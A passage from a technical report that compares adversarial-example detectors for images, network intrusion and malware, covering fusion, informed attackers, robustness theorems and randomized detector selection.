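
Suppose all four detectors output 0.1 for an altered image. The fused output is also 0.1 and the largest divergence is zero, the best possible result by this measure, but the attack still gets through. If one of the four had correctly output 0.9, the fused output would be 0.5 and the largest divergence would rise to 0.37, even though the defender would be better off.

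The guarantee would be more useful if each detector gave the true probability of alteration whenever the attacker used the corresponding attack. The fused output would then be fairly close to the true probability whichever attack the attacker chose. But a detector trained on one attack is unlikely to be that well calibrated, as the results for synthetic voices showed. Even with well-calibrated detectors, the guarantee would cover the accuracy of the probabilities, and the miss rate would still depend on the threshold.

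The paper's "regret" measures how far a detector's output diverges from that of another detector, which may itself be wrong. This is also different from the gap in miss rates calculated for ISO's two systems.

The paper includes a separate bound for unseen attacks:

error on the new attack ≤ error on known attacks + distance between the two kinds of altered image + a term for inputs whose correct answer differs between the two settings.

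The distance runs from 0 to 2. With a 5% error on known attacks, a distance of 0.1 and a last term of zero, the error on the new attack can be at most 15%. But if the new attack produces images that the known attacks never would, the distance is 2 and the bound allows any error rate. A defender also can't calculate the bound in advance, because measuring the distance requires examples of the new attack.

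### How well fusion worked

Granese and colleagues trained four small detectors, one for each objective. For training, they used only attacks made with one algorithm, under an L∞ cap of 0.125 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The detectors were deliberately simple and used only the classifier's output scores. Each was clearly worse than NSS overall, and the Gini detector missed every image in one of the attacks tested.

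In the first test, a single good detector, NSS, usually beat the optimal combination of four weak ones, even though conditions were close to those the theory assumes. The attacks used the same four objectives and the same algorithm as in training. When the cap was also the same, NSS had an AUROC of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 under the per-image rule, compared with 96.8% for fusion. NSS beat the fusion of all four detectors at five of six caps. The exception was the smallest cap, where fusion scored 95.6% and NSS 87.3%.

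Fusion did better on the wider range of attacks from the MEAD study, most of which were not used to train any of the four detectors. On CIFAR-10, it beat NSS on 19 of the 24 combinations of method and cap. Its AUROC averaged 81.0% over the same four groups as before, against 71.8% for NSS.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | NSS | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cap of 10, four attacks | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| L1 cap of 40, four attacks | 76.1% | 92.1% |
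| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 56.4% | 53.4% |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 66.1% | 86.1% |
| L∞ cap of 0.0625, 12 attacks | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| L∞ cap of 0.125, 13 attacks | 9.4% | 88.9% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.5% | 82.7% |

The largest gain, 79.5 points, is on the combination of 13 attacks and is due to one of them, Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. NSS scores 9.4% against Square Attack, so it nearly always rates the altered images as less suspicious than unaltered ones. It scores at least 99.3% against each of the other 12 attacks. The median gain over the 24 combinations, about 13 points, is a better guide to what fusion adds.

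Some of that gain depends on how strong the training attacks were. When the four detectors were trained with a cap of 0.03125, the same as for NSS, fusion averaged 74.9%, only 3 points above NSS. With a training cap of 0.5, fusion averaged 67.5%, below NSS. A defender who doesn't know what attack strength to expect could therefore lose more by training at the wrong strength than fusion gains. The comparisons with NSS also don't show how much of the benefit comes from the minimax weights, since a plain average of the four outputs might have done nearly as well.

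The paper also reports large gains on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but some of the NSS figures there can't be right. They include an AUROC of 91.3% alongside a false-alarm rate of 0.0% at 95% detection, but that false-alarm rate would imply an AUROC of about 95% or more.

Adding a better detector to the pool sometimes helps. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, added NSS as a fifth detector for the attacks on which the other four had done worse than their competitor. The five did better than the four in every case, and usually better than NSS alone. But in one of the later paper's tests on SVHN, adding NSS raised the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 6% to 13%. The rule gives weight to any detector with an extreme output, whether or not it is right, so a buyer should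 test the combination.

In 2024, Granese and colleagues also tried a harder set of attacks by adapting AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks for testing classifiers, to the per-image rule. Fusion's AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 57% to 79%, depending on the cap. For L∞ attacks it averaged 76.7%, compared with 89.0% on the MEAD attacks, even though each MEAD combination pooled 12 or 13 attacks. The choice of attacks can matter more than their number, so a detector that catches every version of an image in one test may still miss a version made by a better method.

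## Altered images: attackers who know about the detector

The MEAD test assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and alters an image only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools both. This knowledge helps far more against some detectors than others, so it can change which one a defender should choose.

### Three levels of knowledge

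Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three attackers, all of whom know the classifier:

- An unaware attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- A partly informed attacker knows the detector's design and how its makers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data.
- A fully informed attacker has a complete copy of the detector.

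They run the tests in a particular order, because one result can make another test unnecessary:

| Order | Attacker | If the detector fails | If the detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unaware | It will fail the other two tests as well | Run the next test |
| 2 | Fully informed | Run the next test | It will also pass against a partly informed attacker |
| 3 | Partly informed | Keeping the parameters secret doesn't protect it | It is safe only while the parameters stay secret |

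Extra knowledge never makes attackers weaker, because they can always ignore it. For the third test, the tester builds a separate copy of the detector from different data, finds images that get past the copy, and tries them on the original.

If a detector fails a test, the result is conclusive because the tester has the images that got through, but a pass may only mean that the tester's attack was poor. One of the ten detectors runs the classifier about 30 times, with random parts of it switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary. It caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first fully informed attack. They could have reported a partial success for the defence, but they worked out why the attack had failed and revised it. The new version got through 98% of the time.

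### How the ten detectors did

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using a stronger attack than the detectors' designers had. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against a fully informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

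Results against an unaware attacker were also a poor guide to which detector would hold up best against an informed one. A detector trained to treat altered images as an eleventh category, alongside the ten digits, caught 98.5% of an unaware attacker's digits. The detector with random switching caught 75%, though the two false-alarm rates may have differed. A fully informed attacker beat the eleventh-category detector every time with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone, but needed changes about 80% larger to get past random switching.

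Keeping the details of the random-switching detector secret added little protection. When Carlini and Wagner attacked their own copy of it, 90% of the altered digits also got past the original. Making the alterations 15% larger raised this to 98%.

### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

Carlini and Wagner wanted designers to show that attacks fail even when the attacker knows everything about the detector. Miller and colleagues thought this requirement was unrealistic, and perhaps impossible to meet at an acceptable false-alarm rate. They argued that only an insider would know that much, and that organisations have other controls against insiders. A defender can also install several detectors and choose one at random for each image, so that even an insider can't predict which one will check it.

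Their preferred test uses an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. Attackers can learn how a classifier behaves by sending it images and reading the answers, but they can't study the detector this way if the system never reveals that it has flagged something. That assumption is reasonable when a detector quietly alerts staff, but less so when a website blocks flagged pictures, since the attacker can see which ones were blocked.

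Miller and colleagues also noted that nobody had shown that an attacker's own copy of a detector would closely match the real one. A close match may not be necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, images that got past a copy usually got past the original too. For another of the ten detectors, a copy built from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, was good enough for this.

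### Larger changes are easier to detect

Miller and colleagues' other objection concerns attack strength. Other researchers had drawn the attacker's success as a curve that keeps rising with the size of the change. That is right for a classifier on its own, but with a detector present the attack has to fool one and avoid the other:

success rate = share of images that fool the classifier × share of those that the detector misses.

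Larger changes to an image are more likely to fool the classifier but usually less likely to escape the detector, so the share of images that do both can peak at a medium-sized change. This happened when Miller and colleagues tested a detector called ADA on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. The share peaked at about 13% for an attacker who knew only the classifier and about 25% for a fully informed one. At the second peak, nearly every image fooled the classifier and ADA caught roughly three quarters of them.

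Miller and colleagues accept that ADA doesn't defeat a fully informed attacker, but point out that it makes the attacker work harder. On their computer, even an attack that ignored the detector took 0.72 seconds per image, over 600 times as long as ADA needed to check one. But an attacker could easily spare 0.72 seconds per image, or even ten times that.

A peak in the middle means that a test at one strength can pick the wrong detector. Here are invented figures for two detectors with the same false-alarm rate:

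| Size of change | Fools the classifier | Detector A misses | Success against A | Detector B misses | Success against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 24% | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 28% | 30% | 21% |
| 4 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 15% | 15% |

A tester who tried only the largest change would choose A, which lets through 1% of attacks while B lets through 15%. But an attacker who can make a change of 5 can also make a change of 3, and then 28% get past A and 21% get past B. The tester should therefore try a range of strengths (a strength sweep) and report each detector's worst result. A would be the better choice only if something forced attackers to make large changes, for instance if the website compressed every upload so heavily that small changes disappeared.

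The same reasoning gives a simple check on published results. Tests usually cap how much an attacker can change the image instead of fixing the amount, so raising the cap only adds options. If an attack succeeds less often as the cap rises, it isn't finding the best changes available, and a better attack would succeed more often.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Even a careful sweep can only use attacks the tester knows how to make. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) offers a different check, which compares a detector's claimed performance with what researchers have achieved for classifiers.

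A detector and classifier can work together as a system that either labels an image or flags it. Tramèr calls the system robust on an image at distance *ε* if it labels the original correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within *ε*. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never flags anything and is robust at distance *ε*/2 on at least as large a share of images.

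Suppose *ε* is 8, the original is a photo of a ship, and an attacker has changed it by at most 4. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector doesn't flag it, the classifier gives the system's label. That label must be "ship", because the image is within 8 of the original.
2. If the detector does flag it, the classifier searches all the images within 4 of the one it received until it finds one that the detector doesn't flag. The search can't come up empty, because the original is within 4 and the detector doesn't flag it.
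3. The classifier gives the label of whichever image it found. That image may not be the original, but it is at most 4 + 4 = 8 away from it. The system flags or correctly labels everything within 8, so an unflagged image must have the label "ship".

Engineers use the same argument for codes that protect messages from noise. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. It can correct only one, by taking the majority. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

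Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at distance 4 into a detector that is robust at distance 8. The detector flags any image that has a differently labelled image within 4 of it. An altered image would get past the detector only if everything within 4 of it had the same wrong label. But the image halfway between the altered image and the original is within 4 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. The drawback is that the detector may also flag genuine images on which the classifier isn't robust.

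### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a claim about a detector is also a claim about a classifier, and researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly. It doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, and it doesn't provide a practical classifier, because searching every image within a given distance would take far too long.

To make the comparison, Tramèr adds up a system's possible errors:

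share of images handled wrongly ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + the classifier's ordinary error rate.

Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier far better than any then known. One was a 2019 detector from Miller's group, apparently the one behind the 25% figure, since the numbers match. Its results implied a classifier that would be right on 75% of altered CIFAR-10 photos, at a distance where the best existing classifier was right on 30%. For LID, one of the detectors in the MEAD study, the implied accuracy on handwritten digits was 99%, compared with 72% for the best existing classifier. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers had tested only fixed attacks and assumed that their detectors would stop all others.

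The implied classifier is allowed unlimited computing time, so a defender could argue that perhaps it should beat existing ones. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, and that what's lacking seems to be training data. This answer is evidence for the check rather than proof, and the check would be much weaker if someone found a way to gain robustness from more computing time.

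Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem well. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 photos when each pixel could change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The theorem implies that a slow detector exists with the same 39% robustness when each pixel can change by up to 8, and the best practical detector achieved 37% at that limit.

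The theorem applies only when distance is measured so that two changes of 4 never add up to more than 8. The usual measure for patches pasted onto an image, the number of neighbouring pixels covered, doesn't have this property. The theorem also applies only to detectors that are claimed to stop every change within a given distance. It therefore gives no reason to doubt the results of a specialised detector meant only to catch one known method, used by attackers who won't adapt.

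### Training a detector on attacks aimed at itself

A designer can prepare a detector for informed attackers by attacking it during training and teaching it to recognise the results. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, did this with a method called RADAR. They took six detectors already trained to recognise a standard attack on the classifier and trained them further on attacks by a fully informed attacker. The table shows averages over the six detectors. Its success rates are for informed attacks when the detector flags 5% of genuine images.

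| | Before: AUROC, ordinary attack | Before: AUROC, informed attack | Before: attacker's success | After: AUROC, ordinary attack | After: AUROC, informed attack | After: attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 13% | 84% | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| ImageNet (50 categories) | 100% | 0% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0% |

Before the extra training, the detectors performed perfectly against the attack they were built for but did far worse than guessing against an attacker who knew about them.

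The average drop in AUROC on ordinary attacks was at most 2 points, but some detectors lost more. The worst affected fell from 100% to 95% on ImageNet. With that detector, the whole system's accuracy was 70% on unaltered images, 61% under the ordinary attack and 69% under the informed attack, so the detector had become better against the informed attack than against the ordinary one.

It is much less clear whether the gain carries over to other attacks. Lapid and colleagues trained their detectors on one informed attack and tested them on that attack, a closely related one from the same earlier paper, and the ordinary attack the detectors already knew. All three cap the change to each pixel. The gain carried over to attacks on other classifiers, with AUROCs mostly of 99% or more, but none of these tests used a different type of change, such as a rotation. Miller and colleagues describe an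 earlier detector, also trained on example attacks, that did well against them but poorly against an unfamiliar strategy.

The table's figures for the informed attack may also understate the risk. They use a cap of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. When Lapid and colleagues varied the cap, attackers generally did worse as it rose, and at some caps they succeeded up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker with a cap of 16 can still make smaller changes, so the highest success rate across the caps describes the risk better than the 1% or 0% in the table. The drop in success at higher caps also suggests that the attack could have been stronger.

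Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, one of the six detectors stopped every informed attack at the cap of 16, with 5% false alarms and a classifier that was wrong on 5.8% of unaltered photos. Together, these errors affect at most 10.8% of images, which would imply a classifier that is right on at least 89% at a cap of 8. The classifier that Tramèr used for comparison was right on 79% at a cap of 4 and 59% at a cap of 10. Either RADAR is also a breakthrough in classification, or a stronger attack would get past it.

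### A 2025 test of four other detectors

More recent detectors still have trouble with informed attackers. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared a new detector with three established ones (LID, Mahalanobis and ACGAN). The new detector, which needs no examples of attacks, trains small "student" networks to match a larger "teacher" network on genuine images, then flags any image on which they differ from it.

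Rojas set a false-alarm rate of 10% and varied how much of the informed attacker's effort went into avoiding the detector, then reported each attack's best result. On handwritten digits, the attack failed against all four detectors. On house numbers, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the new detector and nearly always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its success rate was very high against every detector tested.

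A buyer who tested only against an unaware attacker would have had little warning of this. In that test, the new detector was only slightly better than Mahalanobis on house numbers. Mahalanobis was clearly the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the informed attacker still got past it. The 20% may also be too low, since Rojas limited the attack to 20 steps per image and acknowledges that more steps might have raised its success rate.

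### Scoring a defence against specialists

A sweep covers one type of attack at many strengths, and MEAD covers several methods at once. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) does both, with nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The types include pixel changes kept under a set limit, colour shifts and small distortions of shape. The benchmark tests classifiers, but its scoring method would also suit detectors.

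For each attack in the grid, Dai and colleagues trained a small specialised classifier on exactly that attack. They then scored each general defence by its competitiveness ratio:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × the defence's accuracy / the specialised classifier's accuracy.

A score of 100 means the defence does as well as the specialist, and a larger network can score above 100. The benchmark ranks defences by their average ratio over the grid and, separately, by their lowest ratio.

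The ratio resembles regret but can lead to a different choice, because it gives more weight to attacks that even a specialist handles badly. Suppose the specialists are right on 80% of images under one attack and 20% under another. Defence X gets 60% and 15%, while defence Y gets 75% and 5%. X's largest regret is 20 points and Y's is 15, so Y is better by regret. But X has a ratio of 75% on both attacks, while Y's ratio falls to 25% on the harder one, so X is better by ratio.

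Dai and colleagues also use the specialised classifiers to put attacks on a common scale of difficulty. Colour shifts and shape distortions have no shared unit of size, but they can be compared by how often the specialised classifier for each attack mislabels the altered images. The paper uses this scale to measure whether a defence's accuracy changes sharply between attacks of similar difficulty.

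Among the 16 classifiers in the 2023 paper, the highest average ratio was 67.76. The highest minimum ratio was only 3.30, and a different classifier achieved it. If the specialist is right 60% of the time, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of about 2%, whereas guessing among ten categories would give 10%. The three classifiers with the highest minimum ratios ranked fourth to sixth by average.

Choosing by the worst case here would mean accepting lower accuracy on unaltered images, since the worst-case winner was right on 72% of them and the average winner on 89%. The defender would still have a classifier that fails almost completely against its worst attack.

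More training didn't solve this. When Dai and colleagues trained a classifier for longer, its average ratio rose but its lowest ratio fell. The decline came only from elastic attacks, which bend the image slightly and weren't part of the training. Adding a million computer-generated training images raised the average but left the lowest ratio about the same. A designer who tracked only the average would have seen improvement in both experiments.

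In October 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still listed the same nine attack types and 20 strengths, with rankings only for CIFAR-10. Extending the method takes a lot of computation because Dai and colleagues averaged three training runs for each specialist, or 540 runs across all 180 combinations of attack type and strength.

To score detectors this way, a tester would replace accuracy with the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and train a specialised detector for each attack. The tester would then set the standard for each attack, so it wouldn't depend on what vendors sell. This would avoid one problem with the regret calculated for ISO's two systems, where a new product could reverse the choice between two existing ones.

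## Malware and network intrusion: planning for weak and strong attackers

Malware authors and network intruders also alter their files and traffic to escape detection. Some run a downloaded tool, while others study the detector they want to beat. A company choosing between a specialised and a general detector seldom knows how many of its attackers are of each kind.

### Training on one attack and testing on the rest

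An intrusion-detection system reads records of network traffic and flags the hostile ones. As with images, an attacker can fool it by slightly altering a hostile record. Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, built detectors that look for such changes and tested them on four ways of making them:

- FGSM changes the numbers in a single step.
- PGD repeats smaller steps of the same kind.
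- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the system's border between hostile and harmless.
- Carlini-Wagner uses an optimisation algorithm to find a small change that works.

The table gives their results on NSL-KDD, a standard set of traffic records. Half of the records in each test set were altered and half were clean. The score is the share of records that the detector classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

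| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 95.4% | 51.0% | 86.8% |
| PGD | 93.5% | 99.1% | 51.1% | 79.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.4% | 54.3% | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepFool | 80.8% | 72.3% | 52.7% | 100.0% |
| Equal mix of all four | 98.2% | 99.8% | 88.9% | 99.7% |

The four specialised detectors average 98.0% on the attack each was trained on and 71.5% on the others. FGSM and PGD are closely related, and training on one works well against the other. The three detectors not trained on Carlini-Wagner do little better than guessing against it.

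The FGSM detector classified 99.9% of records correctly when tested on FGSM, so it must have flagged almost no clean traffic. If the clean half of the data was the same in every test, as the paper describes, its 51% score on Carlini-Wagner means it missed about 98% of those attack records.

The mixed detector scores only slightly below each attack's specialist, by 1.7 points on FGSM and 4.2 points on Carlini-Wagner. If a defender expects mostly FGSM with some Carlini-Wagner, the break-even formula used for ISO's two systems gives the mixed detector a better average than the FGSM specialist once Carlini-Wagner makes up more than about 4% of attacks. But the mixed detector was trained on all four attacks, so its scores don't show how it would do against a fifth.

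Training on a mix of attacks isn't always best. On a second dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the detector trained only on Carlini-Wagner averaged 95.2% over the four attacks, with a lowest score of 89.1%. The mixed detector averaged 94.9%, with a lowest score of 88.4%. The gaps are small, but they suggest that training on one attack can be enough if it is the right one. On NSL-KDD, though, the detector trained only on Carlini-Wagner was nearly useless against PGD, so it is hard to know in advance which attack to train on.

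Each row of the table already shows the combined result of nine detectors, which use different groups of traffic features. The fusion method, Dempster-Shafer, multiplies the detectors' probabilities that a record is altered, does the same for the probabilities that it is clean, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. If three detectors give probabilities of 0.99, 0.4 and 0.4 that a record is altered, the combined probability is 0.98, whereas a majority vote would classify the record as clean.

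With mixed training, the fused detector scored at least 88.9% on every attack, while the best single detector's lowest score was 80.4%. A majority vote scored only 55.1% on Carlini-Wagner, probably because that attack changes few features and most of the nine detectors missed it. Fusion helped much less in another design, where three detectors used nearly the same information.

Fusion did not make up for missing training examples either. After training on FGSM alone, one of the nine detectors scored 66% on Carlini-Wagner, but the fused score was 51%.

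All these attackers knew the intrusion-detection system but not the added detectors. Debicha and colleagues also changed recorded features rather than live traffic, so some altered records may not correspond to a workable attack.

### Average loss or worst loss

A developer who has examples of several attacks must decide how much each should count in training. Training reduces the loss, a number that rises as the detector's output gets further from the right answer. The developer can minimise either the average loss over the attacks or the largest loss on any single attack. This choice is much like the one between the average-case and worst-case criteria.

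In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) compared the two and their own method, which tunes the weight of each attack. Their detectors classify traffic or programs directly as malicious or harmless. The table shows the share of altered samples that the detector caught, for network traffic (CICIDS2017) and malware (Bodmas).

| Attack | Traffic: average loss | Traffic: worst loss | Traffic: tuned weights | Malware: average loss | Malware: worst loss | Malware: tuned weights |
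|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 14.7% | 88.6% | 91.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| JSMA | 4.9% | 3.9% | 98.2% | 32.1% | 27.0% | 99.1% |
| ZOSGD | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Boundary Attack | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 74.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive attacker | 4.9% | 3.9% | 98.2% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 91.0% |

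On malware, worst-loss training had a slightly higher average over the six attacks than average-loss training (64.4% against 63.8%), but its lowest result was worse (0.6% against 14.7%). This is the reverse of what one would expect from the two training objectives.

A likely reason is that worst-loss training uses only the altered version of each file that currently has the highest loss. The Boundary Attack searches along the border between malicious and harmless for the smallest change that works. The versions it produces probably seldom have the highest loss, so the developer would hardly ever train on them. A low training loss on the hardest example therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate on every attack, and a buyer should ask for the miss rate on each one.

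The adaptive attacker in the last row can combine the attacks in any proportion, but it does best by using the single most successful attack on every file, so its result always equals the lowest figure in the column. An attacker who could pick the best attack for each file would do at least as well, as MEAD's per-image test showed for pictures.

Zhang and colleagues' method takes this into account. It searches for the training weights that make the detector most often withstand all the altered versions of the same file, using the results from earlier sets of weights to pick the next set to try. The gain against the adaptive attacker is very large, but the test used the same six attacks as the training. The paper also has a data problem. Its figures for two further datasets, one of spam and one of Android traffic, differ by a whole number in every cell, which separate experiments would be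 very unlikely to produce. Someone should repeat the experiment before a buyer relies on it.

More recent work suggests that training on several attacks helps against those attacks but less reliably against others. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) tested a malware detector on five attacks. Training on altered samples reduced the success of all five, though the strongest still succeeded 34.0% of the time. A different defence, which cleans up the detector's input first, made attacks on the extracted features less successful but attacks on the program file more successful. *Phantomware* (2026) reviews an earlier method that trained on the strongest of several attacks, and concludes that the greater variety did not make the detector robust to unknown future variants.

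Training on diverse attacks can also increase false alarms. According to *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), a detector called PAD-SMA generalised better after such training but was less accurate on harmless programs.

### When the share of strong attackers is unknown

Suppose weak attackers can use only attack A, while strong attackers can use A or B and choose whichever works better. A company is comparing two detectors with the same false-alarm rate:

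| | Misses of A | Misses of B | Weak attackers get through | Strong attackers get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised detector | 2% | 60% | 2% | 60% |
| General detector | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The specialised detector is 8 points better against weak attackers (*g*) and 40 points worse against strong ones (*h*). The break-even share of attacks from strong attackers is therefore *g* / (*g* + *h*) = 8/48, or one in six. Above that share, the general detector is better.

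Strong attackers may also do more harm when they succeed, for instance by encrypting a whole company's files where a weak attacker would infect one laptop. If a strong attacker's success does *r* times as much harm as a weak attacker's, the formula becomes

break-even share of strong attackers = *g* / (*g* + *h*·*r*).

| Harm from a strong attacker, relative to a weak one | Break-even share |
|---|---|
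| One fifth | 50% |
| Half | 29% |
| Equal | 17% |
| 5 times | 3.8% |
| 10 times | 2.0% |

When a strong attacker does ten times as much harm as a weak one, the company should buy the general detector even if only one attack in 50 is strong. But a strong attacker who only wants to copy one document may do less harm than a weak one who crashes the company's servers.

The company can often give only a range for the share of strong attackers. If the range is 5% to 30% and all attacks do equal harm, the specialised detector is better by 5.6 points at the low end and the general one by 6.4 points at the high end. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the general detector, but only narrowly. Because both average miss rates rise linearly with that share, this criterion always picks the detector that is better at the midpoint of the range, here 17.5%. If the whole range lies on one side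 of the break-even point, the company can choose a detector without a more precise estimate.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) faced a similar choice in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, which used real Windows malware from 2024. They retrained a detector every month and tried to protect it against two kinds of attack. In the first, PGD, the attacker has a full copy of the detector. They used a weak version of PGD and a strong version that allows changes four times as large. In the second, MalGuise, the attacker alters a working program and needs only the detector's scores. The table averages the results over false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

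| Extra training | Detects unaltered malware | Strong PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Against weak PGD | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| Against strong PGD | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Against MalGuise | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |

Training against weak PGD cut the success of that attack from 100% to 3.2%, but the strong version still usually got through. Training against the strong version worked much better, at the price of missing more ordinary malware. Suppose that a share of attackers use strong PGD and the rest send unaltered malware. The detector trained against weak PGD would miss about 33% of the unaltered malware and 84% of the strong attacks, while the one trained against strong PGD would miss about 43% and 49%. The break-even share is about 21%. (This is approximate, because Li and colleagues measured attack success only on malware that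 all their detectors had caught before it was altered.)

Few companies are likely to face so many attackers of this kind. The attacker needs a complete copy of the detector, and PGD here changes the detector's representation of a program, so the result may not correspond to any program that runs. MalGuise is more realistic, and training against it lowered ordinary detection by only 0.3 points. A company worried mainly about attacks like MalGuise has a good case for the specialised training, even though it gave no protection against PGD.

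These figures could also change from month to month. In Li and colleagues' data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. *More Is Never Less* (2026) runs five attacks every month on detectors that are retrained monthly, because each update may make a detector more or less robust. Another test adds altered malware to the retraining data, as would happen if a company retrained its detector on files that attackers had sent it.

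### Choosing a detector at random

A company may have no general detector to buy but two specialists with opposite gaps. Say the first misses 2% of A and 60% of B, and the second misses 60% of A and 2% of B. Whichever one the company installs, an attacker who knows the choice gets through 60% of the time. If the company instead tosses a coin for each file to decide which detector checks it, the miss rate for either attack is

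(2% + 60%) / 2 = 31%.

Missing 31% of attacks is much better than missing 60%, though still worse than the general detector's 20%. An attacker who knows only that the odds are even can't do better than 31%, but one who sees the result of the toss before choosing an attack gets through 60% of the time again. Tossing a coin also doesn't help against attackers who don't react to the detector. If half of them use A and half use B whatever the company does, either specialist alone would also miss 31%.

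The company need not choose the two specialists with equal probability. If the second specialist missed only 30% of A, the company should use the first for about a third of files, and the miss rate for either attack would be about 21%. Random choice can also improve on using the general detector alone. Using the general detector for 85% of files and the second specialist, with its original miss rates, for the other 15% lowers the highest miss rate from 20% to 17.5%, because the specialist is much better against B.

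Running both specialists on every file and flagging it if either one does would catch even more attacks, since at most 2% of A or B would get through. Li and colleagues propose a combination of this kind for PGD and MalGuise but haven't tested it. But false alarms could double, and the company would have to pay for two checks per file. Random choice makes most sense when the company can't afford the second check.

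Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, work through a small example of why randomness helps. Put in terms of detectors, attacks start at 0 on a line and harmless inputs at −1 and +1. One detector accepts only inputs on the left, and the other accepts only inputs on the right. An attacker who can move by 1 always escapes a known detector by moving to the side it accepts. If the defender tosses a coin, moving to either side works only half the time. (The adversary in the example can also move harmless inputs to 0, where both detectors flag them. The total error rate therefore falls from 100% to 75%, not to 50%.)

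The attacker should toss a coin too. If every attack moved right, the defender could catch them all by using only the detector that accepts the left. When both sides choose at random with even odds, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that games of this type always have at least an approximate equilibrium. As in the game behind minimax fusion, which side moves first makes essentially no difference, so a defender who has chosen the best odds loses nothing if the attacker learns them.

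*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves, for its own model of the attacker, that some random mixture of classifiers beats any fixed classifier in the worst case. The proof assumes the defender can build a new classifier to cover the first one's weakness. A company choosing from a catalogue may not find a product that does this, so a mixture of two products on the market won't necessarily beat a third, as the 31% and 20% figures show.

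The best odds also depend on what attackers want. In the calculations above, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that the set of classifiers a defender should mix depends on the attacker's payoff. A company that knows its own losses but not the attacker's gains can't work out the ideal mixture.

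### StratDef: mixing malware detectors by threat level

Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, turned these ideas into a system for Android and Windows malware. It prepares a different mixture for each level of threat, in four steps:

1. The defender trains many candidate detectors of different kinds, such as decision trees and neural networks, some of them on altered malware.
2. The defender simulates weak, medium and strong attackers. An attack's strength is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many altered samples it produces with how often they get through. Weak attackers use attacks that score up to 40, medium ones 40 to 80, and strong ones at least 80. The share of altered samples also varies, from none to all.
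3. For each threat level, the defender gives every candidate a score that rewards accuracy and penalises misses and false alarms. The defender then keeps either the five best candidates or the best of each kind.
4. The defender sets the odds of using each remaining detector, and the system draws one at random for each file.

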